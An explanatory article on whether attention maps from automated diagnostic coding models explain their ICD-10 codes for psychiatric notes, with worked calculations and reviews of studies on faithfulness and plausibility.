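# Attention maps as explanations for automated diagnostic coding of psychiatric notes

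## Coding psychiatric notes and how an attention map is made

Clinical coding means translating a patient's record into standard codes for billing, statistics and research. Most health systems take their diagnosis codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In its tenth revision, ICD-10, the codes for mental and behavioural disorders begin with F. F32 stands for a depressive episode, and a further digit adds detail, so F32.0 is a mild episode and F32.9 is an unspecified one.

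Software can read a clinical note and propose diagnostic codes. Many of these programs can also display an attention map, a copy of the note with darker shading on the words that had more weight in the calculation. Some researchers treat the shading as a record of which words in the note support each code. Others argue that it does not explain the code, and some would rather have quotations that a person can check. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the arithmetic behind the shading, which is short enough to do by hand.

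### Who codes a psychiatric record, and why

In England, who assigns the diagnostic codes varies from one National Health Service trust (a local provider organisation) to the next. Under RDaSH's *Clinical coding for inpatient and community services policy*, issued in July 2026 by a mental health trust in the north of the country, an accredited coder from an outside supplier codes each inpatient episode within four weeks. In community services, the clinician who makes the diagnosis enters the code, normally within 24 hours. ELFT's *Clinical coding policy* (2022), from a trust in East London, has clinicians record the ICD-10 codes and an accredited coder validate them for inpatients. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health Foundation Trust's *FOI 0457 2025* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, states that as of 2021 the trust no longer clinically codes, so a program installed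 there would have no professional coder to imitate.

The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from the federal health agencies CMS and NCHS, set the rules for coding with the American version of ICD-10. They describe coding as a joint effort between the coder and the provider, the practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. Federal law makes the rules binding, and their chapter on mental disorders covers codes F01 to F99.

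The uses of coded data vary too. Mersey Care is an English trust whose team codes about 525 consultant episodes a month. Its undated page *Clinical coding* lists health research, public health programmes, epidemiology and the allocation of funds as uses. In English acute hospitals, codes also help to set the payment for a patient's stay, but mental health trusts did not use that system when Mersey Care wrote the page. A wrong F code may therefore lead to a billing error in some places and an error in national statistics in others.

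### What the notes hold

RDaSH's inpatient coder works from the discharge summary, the referral letter, the medical history, doctors' notes, entries by nurses and psychologists, laboratory results and minutes of team meetings. Sometimes the coder has to read the whole record. When something is unclear, the coder must ask the clinician, which a program that only reads text cannot do.

A psychiatric note typically contains a history of present illness, which describes how the current episode developed; a mental state examination, which records the clinician's observations of the patient's appearance, speech, mood, thinking and perception; and sections on medication and the plan. The proportions vary by setting. *Predicting Mental Conditions Based on "History of Present Illness" in Psychiatric Notes* (Tran and Kavuluru, 2017) uses 1,000 initial evaluations that American researchers released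 for a shared competition. The history of present illness in these notes averages 300 words and appears near the top. Further down are a checklist of yes-or-no questions about 13 conditions and sections on violence, substance use, risk factors and treatment. *Automatic mining of symptom severity from psychiatric evaluation notes*, which drew on records from the same project, describes them as free narrative interleaved with question-and-answer pairs such as "History of Drug Use: Yes".

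Inpatient records have more authors. For *Alignment of natural language processing-derived RDoC scores with depression, anhedonia, and anxiety*, researchers at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts combined everything that psychiatrists, nurses, group therapists and other staff wrote about a patient on a given day, including symptoms, observed behaviour and medication. The Korean emergency notes in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* are tidier. Psychiatry residents wrote them in two parts, present illness and assessment, under a professor's supervision.

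Psychiatric notes are hard to obtain. Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, reviewed 101 studies of English psychiatric notes from 2021 to 2025 and found that the data came from 42 institutions and one public dataset, MIMIC-III. It is part of MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston, mostly for patients who received intensive or emergency care. Most research on automated coding uses MIMIC, so most measurements of attention maps come from general hospital notes.

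A hospital discharge summary often names the diagnosis, if only as an abbreviation. Rao and colleagues describe psychiatric documentation as narrative and subjective, with more room for the patient's experience and the clinician's interpretation than for objective measurements. The support for an F code may be spread over several sentences, and the note may never name the disorder. This difference matters for a method that highlights words.

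### A probability for every code

Coding software gives each code on a fixed list a separate probability between 0 and 1. It adds every code whose probability passes a threshold to the record, so a note can end up with no codes, one or twenty. This is usually called multi-label classification. In MIMIC-III, discharge summaries have about 16 codes each from a list of almost 9,000.

*Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent psychiatric system with a much shorter list of 85 codes. It used 79,048 free-text diagnostic descriptions in Spanish from a Madrid hospital group, which a panel of experts had sorted into those codes. The best model, a language model trained further on these descriptions, has one output per code and reached a micro-F1 of 0.866. F1 combines precision (the share of assigned codes that are right) with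 recall (the share of right codes that the program found), and the micro version pools all decisions, so common codes dominate it. The score is high, but the texts are descriptions of a diagnosis, not whole notes. A much simpler model that only counted words reached about 0.84, which suggests that a few keywords are often enough to identify the code in these descriptions. The best model failed entirely on four rare codes, including F32.0, which had only one example. Ortega and colleagues propose attention visualisation as a next step, to supply evidence trails.

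Developers choose the threshold, and the common default is 0.5. *ShifaMind* (2026), a coder for general hospital notes, uses that default for every code, and its F1 for F32.9 on MIMIC-IV, the newer release of the Boston records, is 0.799. Tran and Kavuluru instead tuned a separate threshold for each psychiatric condition, and the network with tuned thresholds scored best in their comparison. Raising a threshold produces fewer false codes but more missed ones. Changing it does not affect the attention map, because the program computes the attention weights before the probability is compared with the threshold.

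### From words to a probability

Most coding maps are based on label-wise attention, which gives each code its own attention weights. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, an influential early version for intensive care discharge summaries. The calculation for one code has four steps.

Making an attention map starts with an encoder, a network that turns each word j of the note into a vector h_j, a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its surroundings. In CAML, the vector summarises a window of ten neighbouring words. Newer coders use a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which a word's vector can carry information from much further away. The shading on a word therefore applies to the vector at that position, which may reflect a good deal more than the word.

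Next comes the attention score. Each code l has a query vector u_l, which the program learned in training. Multiplying u_l and h_j entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, u_l·h_j, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores for all the words into weights:

a_j = softmax(u_l·h_j) = exp(u_l·h_j) / Σ_k exp(u_l·h_k)

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one code add up to 1 across the note. An attention map displays these weights.

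The third step builds a summary of the note for this code, an average of the word vectors in which words with larger weights count for more:

v = Σ_j a_j h_j

Finally, a second learned vector for the code, z_l, turns the summary into a probability:

p = σ(z_l·v), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a total of 0 gives 0.5. CAML also adds a constant for each code before applying the sigmoid. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes two later designs, LAAT and PLM-ICD, which transform the word vectors once more before scoring them and otherwise work the same way.

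During training the program adjusts all these numbers to bring its probabilities closer to the codes that human coders assigned. In the standard designs the training data don't show which words justified a code, because hospital records do not contain that information. The attention weights are therefore a by-product of learning to predict the codes.

Each code has two learned vectors. The query u_l determines how much of each word goes into the summary, and the attention map shows these weights. The map does not show the effect of the output vector z_l, which determines whether that content raises or lowers the code's probability, and by how much.

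### Four chunks, worked through

An invented note with four chunks illustrates the consequence for a depression code. The example treats each chunk as if it were a single word with one vector. Sertraline is an antidepressant.

| Chunk | Attention score (u·h) | Weight (a) | Output score (z·h) | Contribution (a × z·h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "low mood" | 2 | 0.44 | 3 | 1.32 |
| "no psychotic symptoms" | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.00 |
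| "sertraline" | 2 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| "lives with sister" | 0 | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |

The weights come from the softmax. The exponential of 2 is about 7.39 and that of 0 is 1, so the four exponentials add up to 16.78, and a score of 2 gets a weight of 7.39/16.78, or about 0.44. The contributions in the last column can be added because v is a weighted sum, so multiplying z by v gives the same result as multiplying z by each weighted vector and adding the products. The contributions total 1.70, and σ(1.70) is about 0.85. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program assigns the code.

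On the map, "low mood" and "sertraline" are equally bright, although one contributes three times as much to the total as the other (1.32 against 0.44). The map also does not show that "lives with sister" slightly lowered the total, because attention weights are never negative.

The same note has a separate map for every other code. Suppose that, for a psychotic disorder code, "no psychotic symptoms" has an attention score of 2 and the other three chunks have 0. The weight on that chunk is then 0.71. If its output score is −3 and the others are 0, the probability is about 0.11 and the program rejects the code. The weights must add up to 1 whatever the outcome, so the map for the rejected code still has a bright patch. That patch is brighter than anything on the depression map, and it marks the evidence against the code.

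### From weights to shading

Drawing an attention map requires a rule for converting each weight, such as 0.44, into a colour. The choice of rule can change the map as much as the model does. The table applies some common rules to the weights for the depression code.

| Display rule | "low mood" | "no psychotic symptoms" | "sertraline" | "lives with sister" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
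| Divide by the largest weight | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Multiply by 5, cap at 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Hide anything below 0.1 | 0.44 | blank | 0.44 | blank |
| Hide anything below 0.5 | blank | blank | blank | blank |

Every row uses the same model. A rule that shows only the top chunk would have to break a tie and might leave a coder with just "sertraline".

A fixed cut-off is also stricter, relative to the average weight, in longer notes. Since the weights add up to 1, the average weight is about 0.003 in a 300-word history of present illness and 0.0005 in a 2,000-word discharge summary. A cut-off of 0.01 is therefore about three times the average in the history and twenty times the average in the summary.

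Published systems use quite different rules for selecting text by attention weight. Mullenbach and colleagues gave a physician snippets to rate, each containing only the four-word stretch with the highest weight and up to five words on either side for context. Each snippet was at most 14 words long, from summaries that average about 1,500. Li and colleagues take either a fixed number or a fixed percentage of the most heavily weighted tokens (words or pieces of words).

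The model in Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues' *Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks* (2020) weighs the words within each sentence and then the sentences within the note. To shade a word on the map, they multiply its weight by its sentence's weight and by five, a factor they chose empirically, and cap the result at 1. In one intensive care summary from MIMIC-III, the map for heart failure gave a weight of 0.8 to a sentence of past medical history. Within that sentence, "chf", short for congestive heart failure, had a weight of 0.888, and "ef", a measure of how well the heart pumps, had 0.112. Multiplying each by the sentence's weight gives 0.71 and 0.09, a ratio of about eight to one. The final shades are 1 and 0.45, about two to one, so a reader would think "ef" mattered much more than the model's weights indicate.

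Tran and Kavuluru's model also had word and sentence weights, and for display they scaled each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight so that important words in minor sentences would stay visible. A word with weight 0.5 in a sentence with weight 0.04 would get 0.02 from plain multiplication and 0.10 from the square-root rule. Both rules are reasonable ways to draw a readable map, and neither is more correct. In both models the sentence vectors pass through another network layer before the model weights them, so no combination of the word and sentence weights gives the word's exact share of the final summary.

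### One map per code, or one map for all

Tran and Kavuluru's model produces one attention map for all 11 of its conditions, and this difference from CAML matters more than the difference in scaling. The model has one query for words and one for sentences. It builds a single summary of the note and computes all 11 probabilities from that summary. The 11 conditions come from merging some of the 13 on the checklist, and they are answers to interview questions, not ICD codes.

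One of Tran and Kavuluru's notes was positive for both depression and anxiety. The shaded phrases included "feeling down over the past several months" and "feeling worried about career options". Tran and Kavuluru match the first phrase to depression and the second to anxiety, as any clinician would, but the matching comes from clinical knowledge. The model gave each phrase one weight and used that weight to compute the probabilities of depression, anxiety and the nine other conditions, so a reader cannot tell from the map which code a shaded phrase supports.

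Dong and colleagues ran shared and label-wise models on the same discharge summary, whose correct codes included atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and congestive heart failure. The shared-map model highlighted "a fib", "chf" a little less strongly, and "many" from the phrase "many years ago", but it assigned only the code for atrial fibrillation and missed heart failure. Someone who saw "chf" highlighted would naturally but wrongly assume that the model had picked up the heart failure. The label-wise model assigned both codes and drew a map for each. The strongest highlight for atrial fibrillation was "atrial", in the discharge diagnosis, and the strongest for heart failure was "chf", in the medical history. This is a single summary from intensive care, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how often it matters.

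The label-wise model in that comparison differs from the shared version in having separate queries for each code at both levels. Both models are hierarchical, so hierarchy does not explain the shared version's weakness. Separate queries take more memory. For a list of 8,921 codes and a note of 2,500 words, one weight per word per code comes to more than 22 million numbers for a single note. Dong and colleagues could not fit their model on the full MIMIC-III list and ran it on lists of 50 and 20 codes. A psychiatric list like the 85 codes of Ortega and colleagues would need far less memory, so the practical case for a shared map is weaker in psychiatry than in general hospital coding.

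### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attention map for a single code can be judged on two separate qualities, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what influenced the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert would accept as evidence.

The four-chunk note shows how an attention map can be unfaithful. Deleting "low mood" and recomputing the weights over the remaining three chunks lowers the probability of the depression code from 0.85 to 0.66. Deleting "sertraline" instead raises the probability to about 0.91, because most of the freed weight passes to "low mood", which has the higher output score. A map that shades the two chunks equally does not show these opposite effects. This calculation assumes that the other vectors stay the same after a deletion, which would not hold in a transformer. Researchers run deletion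 tests of this kind on real coding models.

Suppose a professional coder judges the plausibility of the same map. The coder would accept "low mood" as support for a depression code. "Sertraline" is more doubtful, since doctors also prescribe it for panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and coding rules may not let a coder infer a diagnosis from a drug. The coder's judgment of each word would not depend on how the model used it.

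A map can accurately show how the model reached a code without highlighting good evidence for that code, or the reverse. In another MIMIC-III summary, the model of Dong and colleagues wrongly assigned a code for primary pulmonary hypertension, a disease of the lung's blood vessels, and highlighted "htn elev lipids", shorthand for ordinary high blood pressure and raised blood fats. The highlighted text is poor evidence for the code, but it may have accurately shown what went wrong inside the model, and Dong and colleagues used it to trace the error to a wrong association that the model had learned.

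Plausibility also depends on which expert judges it. Two psychiatrists who graded symptom severity from the intake records used in *Automatic mining of symptom severity from psychiatric evaluation notes* interpreted the notes differently in around 40% of cases, and a third annotator settled the grade. They were rating severity, not marking evidence for a code, so the figure does not apply directly to highlighting. It does suggest that an expert's highlights on a psychiatric note are a less settled standard than a highlight on "chf" in a cardiac history.

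## The case for attention maps as an evidence trail

Hospitals keep the note and the list of assigned codes, but they rarely keep an evidence trail, meaning a record of which words in the note support each code. Mullenbach and colleagues cited this gap as one reason for building CAML, and they proposed that its attention weights could serve as the trail. Most later designers share that view.

One argument for treating attention maps as an evidence trail is that the model uses the attention weights to compute its prediction. In a label-wise model, the note affects a code's probability only through the weighted average of its word vectors, so a position with a weight near 0 has almost no effect at that step. In a transformer, a low weight is weaker evidence that a word did not matter, because the vectors of other words may already contain information from it.

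The map also takes almost no extra computation, because the program already computes the weights. Deleting words one at a time to see what changes would take 300 extra runs for a 300-word history. Sheu (2020), in *Illuminating the Black Box*, a review for psychiatric researchers, lists the amount of computation as the drawback of methods that alter the input and observe the output.

Attention often improves the coding as well. CAML reached a micro-F1 of 54 out of 100 on the full list of MIMIC-III codes, against 42 for a similar network without attention. Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022) describe HiLAT, a coder for the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III, in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*. When they replaced its attention over sections of the note with a plain average, micro-F1 fell by 8.9 points from 73.5. Taking the maximum instead lowered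 it by only 0.7 points, so attention helped there but wasn't essential.

Attention maps could save coders time by letting them confirm or reject a code from one short snippet instead of a whole discharge summary. Dong and colleagues expect highlights to help coders find the essential part of a long note and notice codes that someone missed. Tran and Kavuluru expect them to speed up work and support quality control in clinics. Neither group timed anyone using the highlights.

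### A trial on psychiatric evaluations

Tran and Kavuluru's study is an early attempt to show that attention maps can serve as an evidence trail for psychiatric text. Of the 1,000 evaluations in the shared competition, 986 had both a history of present illness and the psychiatrist's yes-or-no answers about the patient's conditions. The models predicted the answers for 11 conditions from the history alone. Since the answers came from routine care, nobody had to label the notes by hand.

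Tran and Kavuluru mainly compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network detects short, informative phrases and keeps the strongest match for each pattern it has learned. They considered it effective but unsuitable where people need to interpret the result. Their alternative, ReHAN, processes the words in both directions and uses attention to weight the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the note.

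ReHAN, the model with the attention map, scored a micro-F1 of 61.9, about one point below the convolutional network's 62.8. Tuning a threshold for each condition raised the convolutional network's score to 63.1, but Tran and Kavuluru reported this tuning only for that network. ReHAN found more of the true conditions (65% against 61%) but also raised more false alarms.

A search for the names of the conditions and related terms found only 34% of the true conditions. Most of these histories evidently describe a problem without naming it. A program that can point a coder to these descriptions would therefore be more valuable here than in a discharge summary that names the condition, for example as "chf" (congestive heart failure).

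Tran and Kavuluru illustrate ReHAN's maps with two notes. In one, the shaded phrases include "feeling down over the past several months" and "feeling worried about career options", and the model correctly predicted depression and anxiety, although the note names neither. Tran and Kavuluru also match a third shaded phrase, "losing enjoyment", to anxiety. Loss of enjoyment is a core symptom of depression in ICD-10, so a clinician might well have matched it to depression.

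The same note mentions post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the model correctly predicted no. Tran and Kavuluru credit the surrounding text, in which the psychiatrist leans against the diagnosis because of the score on a PTSD checklist. A search for the disorder's name would probably have returned yes. The map only weakly supports their explanation, because attention weights are unsigned and cannot show that a passage counted against a condition.

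In the other note, the model predicted anxiety where the psychiatrist had answered no. The shaded phrases included "potential anxiety issues", "experiencing anxiety with the move" and "short lived anxiety". Tran and Kavuluru suspect an error in the recorded answer and possibly a missed diagnosis. If they are right, an attention map could help audit human records as well as the model's output.

How far these examples support the case depends on how the model behaves on the other notes. The published scores allow a rough check. In the table, the share of notes the model flags and the score for flagging every note are calculated from the published frequencies, precision and recall.

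| Condition | Notes with the condition | Notes ReHAN flags | ReHAN's F1 | F1 for flagging every note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 77% | about 99% | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Anxiety | 68% | about 93% | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Panic disorder | 47% | about 66% | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| PTSD | 38% | about 37% | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| Psychosis | 25% | about 13% | 28.7 | 40.0 |

Flagging every condition in every note would give a micro-F1 of about 58, not far below ReHAN's 61.9. That strategy scores well on F1 when conditions are common. ReHAN itself predicted depression for almost everyone, so it would probably have predicted it for the first note even if the patient hadn't reported feeling down. The shaded phrase is good evidence of depression, but it may have had little effect on the prediction.

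The anxiety example has a similar problem. The model flags 93% of notes, so a flag is little reason to doubt a psychiatrist who answered no. The phrases themselves are a better reason, but short-lived anxiety about a move is also compatible with that answer. The map was useful for drawing a reader's attention to those phrases, but the reader still has to decide what they mean.

Tran and Kavuluru also looked for misleading words. For each condition, they listed words that ranked among the five most heavily weighted both in a note where the model correctly predicted the condition and in one where it wrongly predicted it. The depression list unsurprisingly includes "crying", "insomnia" and "nightmares", but the psychosis list includes "eating" and "weight". This is probably because ReHAN has one map for all 11 conditions, so a word that matters for an eating disorder also ranks highly in the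 same patient's map when the model is assessing psychosis.

Two details of the method weaken the link between the shading and the prediction. The final prediction averages the outputs of ten trained copies of ReHAN, each with its own attention weights, and Tran and Kavuluru do not state which copy's weights they drew. Their square-root scaling also makes words in minor sentences look more important than they would if the weights were simply multiplied.

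### A physician rates the snippets

Giving each code its own map removes the confusion between conditions. *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes* (Baumel, Nassour-Kassis and colleagues, 2017) did this for sentences in hospital discharge summaries. CAML, published the following year, did it for positions in the text and for all 8,922 codes in its MIMIC-III data. Mullenbach and colleagues based CAML's design on the conjecture that the information relevant to a code sits in short snippets, which could be anywhere in the note and probably differ from code to code. That is plausible for heart failure but less obviously true of psychiatric diagnoses, which may rest on several symptoms and their duration.

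Mullenbach and colleagues also had a physician judge the maps. They randomly sampled 100 predicted codes and, for each code, showed the physician one snippet from each of four methods without naming the methods. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark particularly good ones as highly informative.

CAML's snippet was the stretch of text with the highest attention weight. For the convolutional network without attention and for logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight for each code, Mullenbach and colleagues scored the text by its contribution to the code. The remaining method used no trained coder and picked the four words that best matched the code's official description, with rarer words counting for more.

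| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative | Micro-F1 as a coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 | 54 |
| Match with the code's description | 48 | 20 | assigns no codes |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 | 27 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 | 42 |

CAML had the most highly informative snippets, a result Mullenbach and colleagues emphasise, but it led description matching by two snippets, and description matching led by two in the informative count. It is unclear whether that count includes the highly informative snippets. If it does not, both methods total 68. With one rater and 100 codes, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

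The comparison favored description matching because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the note-code pairs, about 12% of the test set, in which the note and the description share no words and the method finds nothing. This exclusion matters for psychiatry, where a note may describe a disorder without naming it. CAML can always offer a snippet, though not necessarily a good one.

Logistic regression was half as accurate as CAML at assigning codes, but the number of its snippets that the physician judged informative was within five of CAML's. Evidently a program can be much better at assigning codes without being much better at finding evidence for them. In one published example, for systolic heart failure, CAML chose a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not select. Logistic regression chose a passage that mentioned "systolic dysfunction", and the physician marked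 it highly informative.

Some of CAML's failures may be due to wrong codes rather than poor snippets. The sample consisted of predicted codes, some of which must have been wrong, and no snippet can adequately explain a code that the patient should not have. When Dong and colleagues reran CAML on the full list of codes, about 63% of the codes it assigned were correct. In any case, the physician's ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

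### What later designs added

Dong and colleagues made the map finer with HLAN, the label-wise model that gives each code its own weights for both words and sentences. On the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, HLAN reached a micro-F1 of 64.1, compared with 59.4 for a version with one shared map. A third version, which followed Baumel and colleagues in using separate sentence weights for each code but shared word weights, scored 57.2. Fully code-specific maps therefore came with the best coding, but making only the sentence weights code-specific did not improve on the shared map. Because HLAN needs a lot of memory, Dong and colleagues advise using at most 50 codes on a single ordinary graphics processor.

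Other groups kept the label-wise attention and replaced the encoder beneath it. *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (2020) introduced LAAT, which used a recurrent network that reads the note in both directions. *TransICD* (Biswas, Pham and Zhang, 2021) trained a transformer from scratch on discharge summaries. *PLM-ICD* (2022) started from a language model already trained on large amounts of text and was, by its developers' account, the first such coder to be competitive on MIMIC. On the 50-code list, micro-F1 rose from 61.4 with CAML to 71.5 with LAAT and 73.5 with HiLAT.

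HiLAT also starts from a pretrained language model, which accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so Liu and colleagues cut each discharge summary into ten chunks. They computed one set of attention weights within each chunk and another across the chunks, then multiplied the two. To shade each word in the attention map, they added up the weights of its tokens and rescaled the result.

The program discards any text after the tenth chunk. Liu and colleagues noticed that the discharge diagnosis usually comes last, and moved it to the front so that truncation would not remove it from long summaries. CAML has a similar limit of 2,500 tokens. Text beyond the limit is blank on the map, just like text that the model read and gave no weight. A coder checking a long inpatient psychiatric record would need to know whether the model had read a blank passage.

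Some models also use the official code descriptions. Mullenbach and colleagues tried a variant of CAML that pulls each code's output vector towards a vector built from its description. This affects how the summary counts towards the code, but does not directly change the attention weights. *Description-based Label Attention Classifier for Explainable ICD-9 Classification* (Feucht, Wu and colleagues, 2021) builds the query vectors from the descriptions, so that each code starts training with attention drawn to words related to its name. Its classifier beat a simpler one without attention by one to four points, but its best micro-F1 of 62 was well below LAAT's. The approach seems best suited to notes that use the vocabulary of the code book, which many psychiatric histories do not.

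### Errors that a map makes visible

The maps look most useful when the program and the human coder disagree. Dong and colleagues showed an experienced clinician some codes that HLAN had assigned and the hospital's coders had not. In one summary, HLAN's map for atrial fibrillation put all the word weight on the condition's name or abbreviation in three sentences, including the discharge diagnosis. The coders probably missed it. Anyone could check this in a few seconds without knowing anything about the model.

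In another summary, HLAN assigned a code for cancer that had spread to the lung, and the map shaded the word "metastatic" in sentences about pancreatic cancer. Dong and colleagues counted 661 training summaries that mentioned both lung and metastasis, compared with 94 for pancreatic and metastasis. The map led them to a probable cause in the data, which the code alone would not have done.

Liu and colleagues found comparable errors in HiLAT. It assigned severe sepsis to a patient whose note mentioned "possible septic physiology", and highlighted those words, so a coder would see at once that the note expressed only a suspicion. HiLAT also assigned a code for inserting a breathing tube to a patient who had one inserted. The highlights were accurate, but coding standards reserve that code for patients who are not ventilated afterwards. A coder who trusted the highlights and did not know the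 rule would have accepted a wrong code.

The opposite failure is harder to deal with. HiLAT correctly assigned a code for tube feeding, but the shaded text was about the patient's spine, pneumonia and antibiotics, and didn't support the code. A coder could reasonably have rejected the code, or would have had to read the whole note to confirm it.

### Chosen examples and measured maps

Most of this evidence consists of a few examples that the designers picked. Biswas and colleagues present one excerpt with maps for two codes, and conclude that their model's reasoning is highly correlated with the features a human coder would look for. For a urinary tract infection, the model correctly highlighted "urinary tract infection". For a coronary bypass operation, it highlighted "coronary artery" in a mention of coronary artery disease, which is a reason to operate but does not show that the operation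 took place. Feucht and colleagues show one note, with highlights for three codes. Dong and colleagues chose their main example at random and reported odd highlights, such as "age" and "drugs". Liu and colleagues also published failures, but neither group counted how often the maps were right.

Attention maps were hard to evaluate partly because there were few annotations to compare them with. Marking the words that justify a code takes expert time, and *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) dates the first dataset with such annotations for medical codes to 2023, when a team re-annotated part of MIMIC-III. Liu and colleagues called an objective evaluation of their explanations a crucial next step.

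Designers still use label-wise attention, although its value as an explanation remains unsettled. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) adds it to another encoder, and *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes it as a representative approach among systems that score a fixed list of codes. Language models, however, can now write out supporting evidence along with a code.

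*CoLa-ICD* (2026), which presents a general medical coding model aimed at rare codes, reports a test that favours attention. The test removed the five-token window with the highest attention weight for a code and measured how far the code's probability fell, compared with removing a random window of the same length. The probability fell more when the attended window was removed, which is evidence that the weights are not arbitrary. However, a random window is an easy control to beat. Most of a long clinical note has nothing to do with any particular code, so almost any sensible way of choosing words, including a search for the code's name, should do better.

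A harder test would compare the attended words with those another method selected from the same note. In a review for psychiatric researchers, Sheu describes attention heat maps as intuitive but cautions that the weights may not wholly cause a model's decisions.

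## The case that attention maps do not explain the code

Sheu's caution recalls a dispute that began in 2019, when several research groups tested whether the words with the most attention are the ones that drive a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) disputes the claim that attention makes a model interpretable, and cites CAML as one of many works that make it. That year's experiments used film reviews, news, question answering and hospital notes, but no psychiatric notes.

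### Two tests of an explanation

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different output. They mostly tested a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and has one attention step on top, much like LAAT.

For the first test, they scored every word in two other ways. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input at that word, and the deletion score is the change in the output when the word is removed. They compared these rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. In the recurrent network, the average tau between attention and gradients was at most 0.47 on any task, and it was 0.08 on one set of newsgroup posts. In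 a much simpler model, which processes each word separately before the attention step, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Tau counts every pair of words, and most words in a long text are irrelevant, so their ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which averaged over 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and deletion. They also concede that attention might agree with the other measures on the top few words. This is a gap in the test, because those are the words a reader notices on a map.

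For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled these weights at random 100 times per text, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was". The model's output was 0.01 with both maps.

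Such alternatives are easy to find because the weights affect a yes-or-no decision only through a single total. In the four-chunk note, weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0 and 0.10 would give the depression code the same probability as the original weights but leave "sertraline" blank.

### The results on hospital notes

Two of the tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In one, the model predicted whether a summary had the ICD-9 code for diabetes, and in the other it classified a patient's anaemia as chronic or acute.

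| Agreement with attention (Kendall's tau) | Diabetes absent | Diabetes present | Acute anaemia | Chronic anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, recurrent network | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Deletion, recurrent network | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Gradients, simple model | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.38 means that about 69% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was statistically significant for every summary, but mainly because the summaries are long.

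Diabetes was also the main exception in the second test. When a patient had the code, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and very different weights with the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are nearly decisive for diabetes, so moving the weight away from them sharply changes the prediction. When the code was absent, there were no such words to find, and the weights could go almost anywhere with little effect on the prediction. A coder normally sees maps only for assigned codes, so for conditions with similarly decisive words, the exception applies to the maps a coder would see. It is much less certain that it applies to a depression code in a history that never uses the word "depression".

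In a follow-up limited to clinical text, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 acute conditions, none of them psychiatric. They also predicted surgical complications for 7,174 hip and knee patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Attention raised the recurrent network's AUC (the chance, as a percentage, that the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it) by about ten points. But the weights agreed only modestly with gradients (averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.49), and in most cases very different weights left the prediction unchanged.

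Jain and colleagues then replaced the learned weights with word scores from a logistic regression, without retraining the network. For readmission, AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, and for knee surgery it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The largest loss, from 0.86 to 0.81, was for the 25 conditions, the task most like diagnostic coding. The choice of weights evidently mattered more there than for readmission, for which the notes probably contain no single sentence of evidence.

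### Removing the highlighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention step by importance, without considering the original words. Their main model was a hierarchical attention network, the same family as Tran and Kavuluru's ReHAN, trained to sort online reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

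Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. Where it had less, the two weights tended to be close. This supports the maps, and the random-window test in *CoLa-ICD* can show little more than this. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision.

Serrano and Smith then ran a harder test. They removed vectors in order of attention until the decision changed, then repeated this in order of the gradient. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. In every model whose encoder mixes neighbouring words, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Often most of the text had to be removed before the decision changed.

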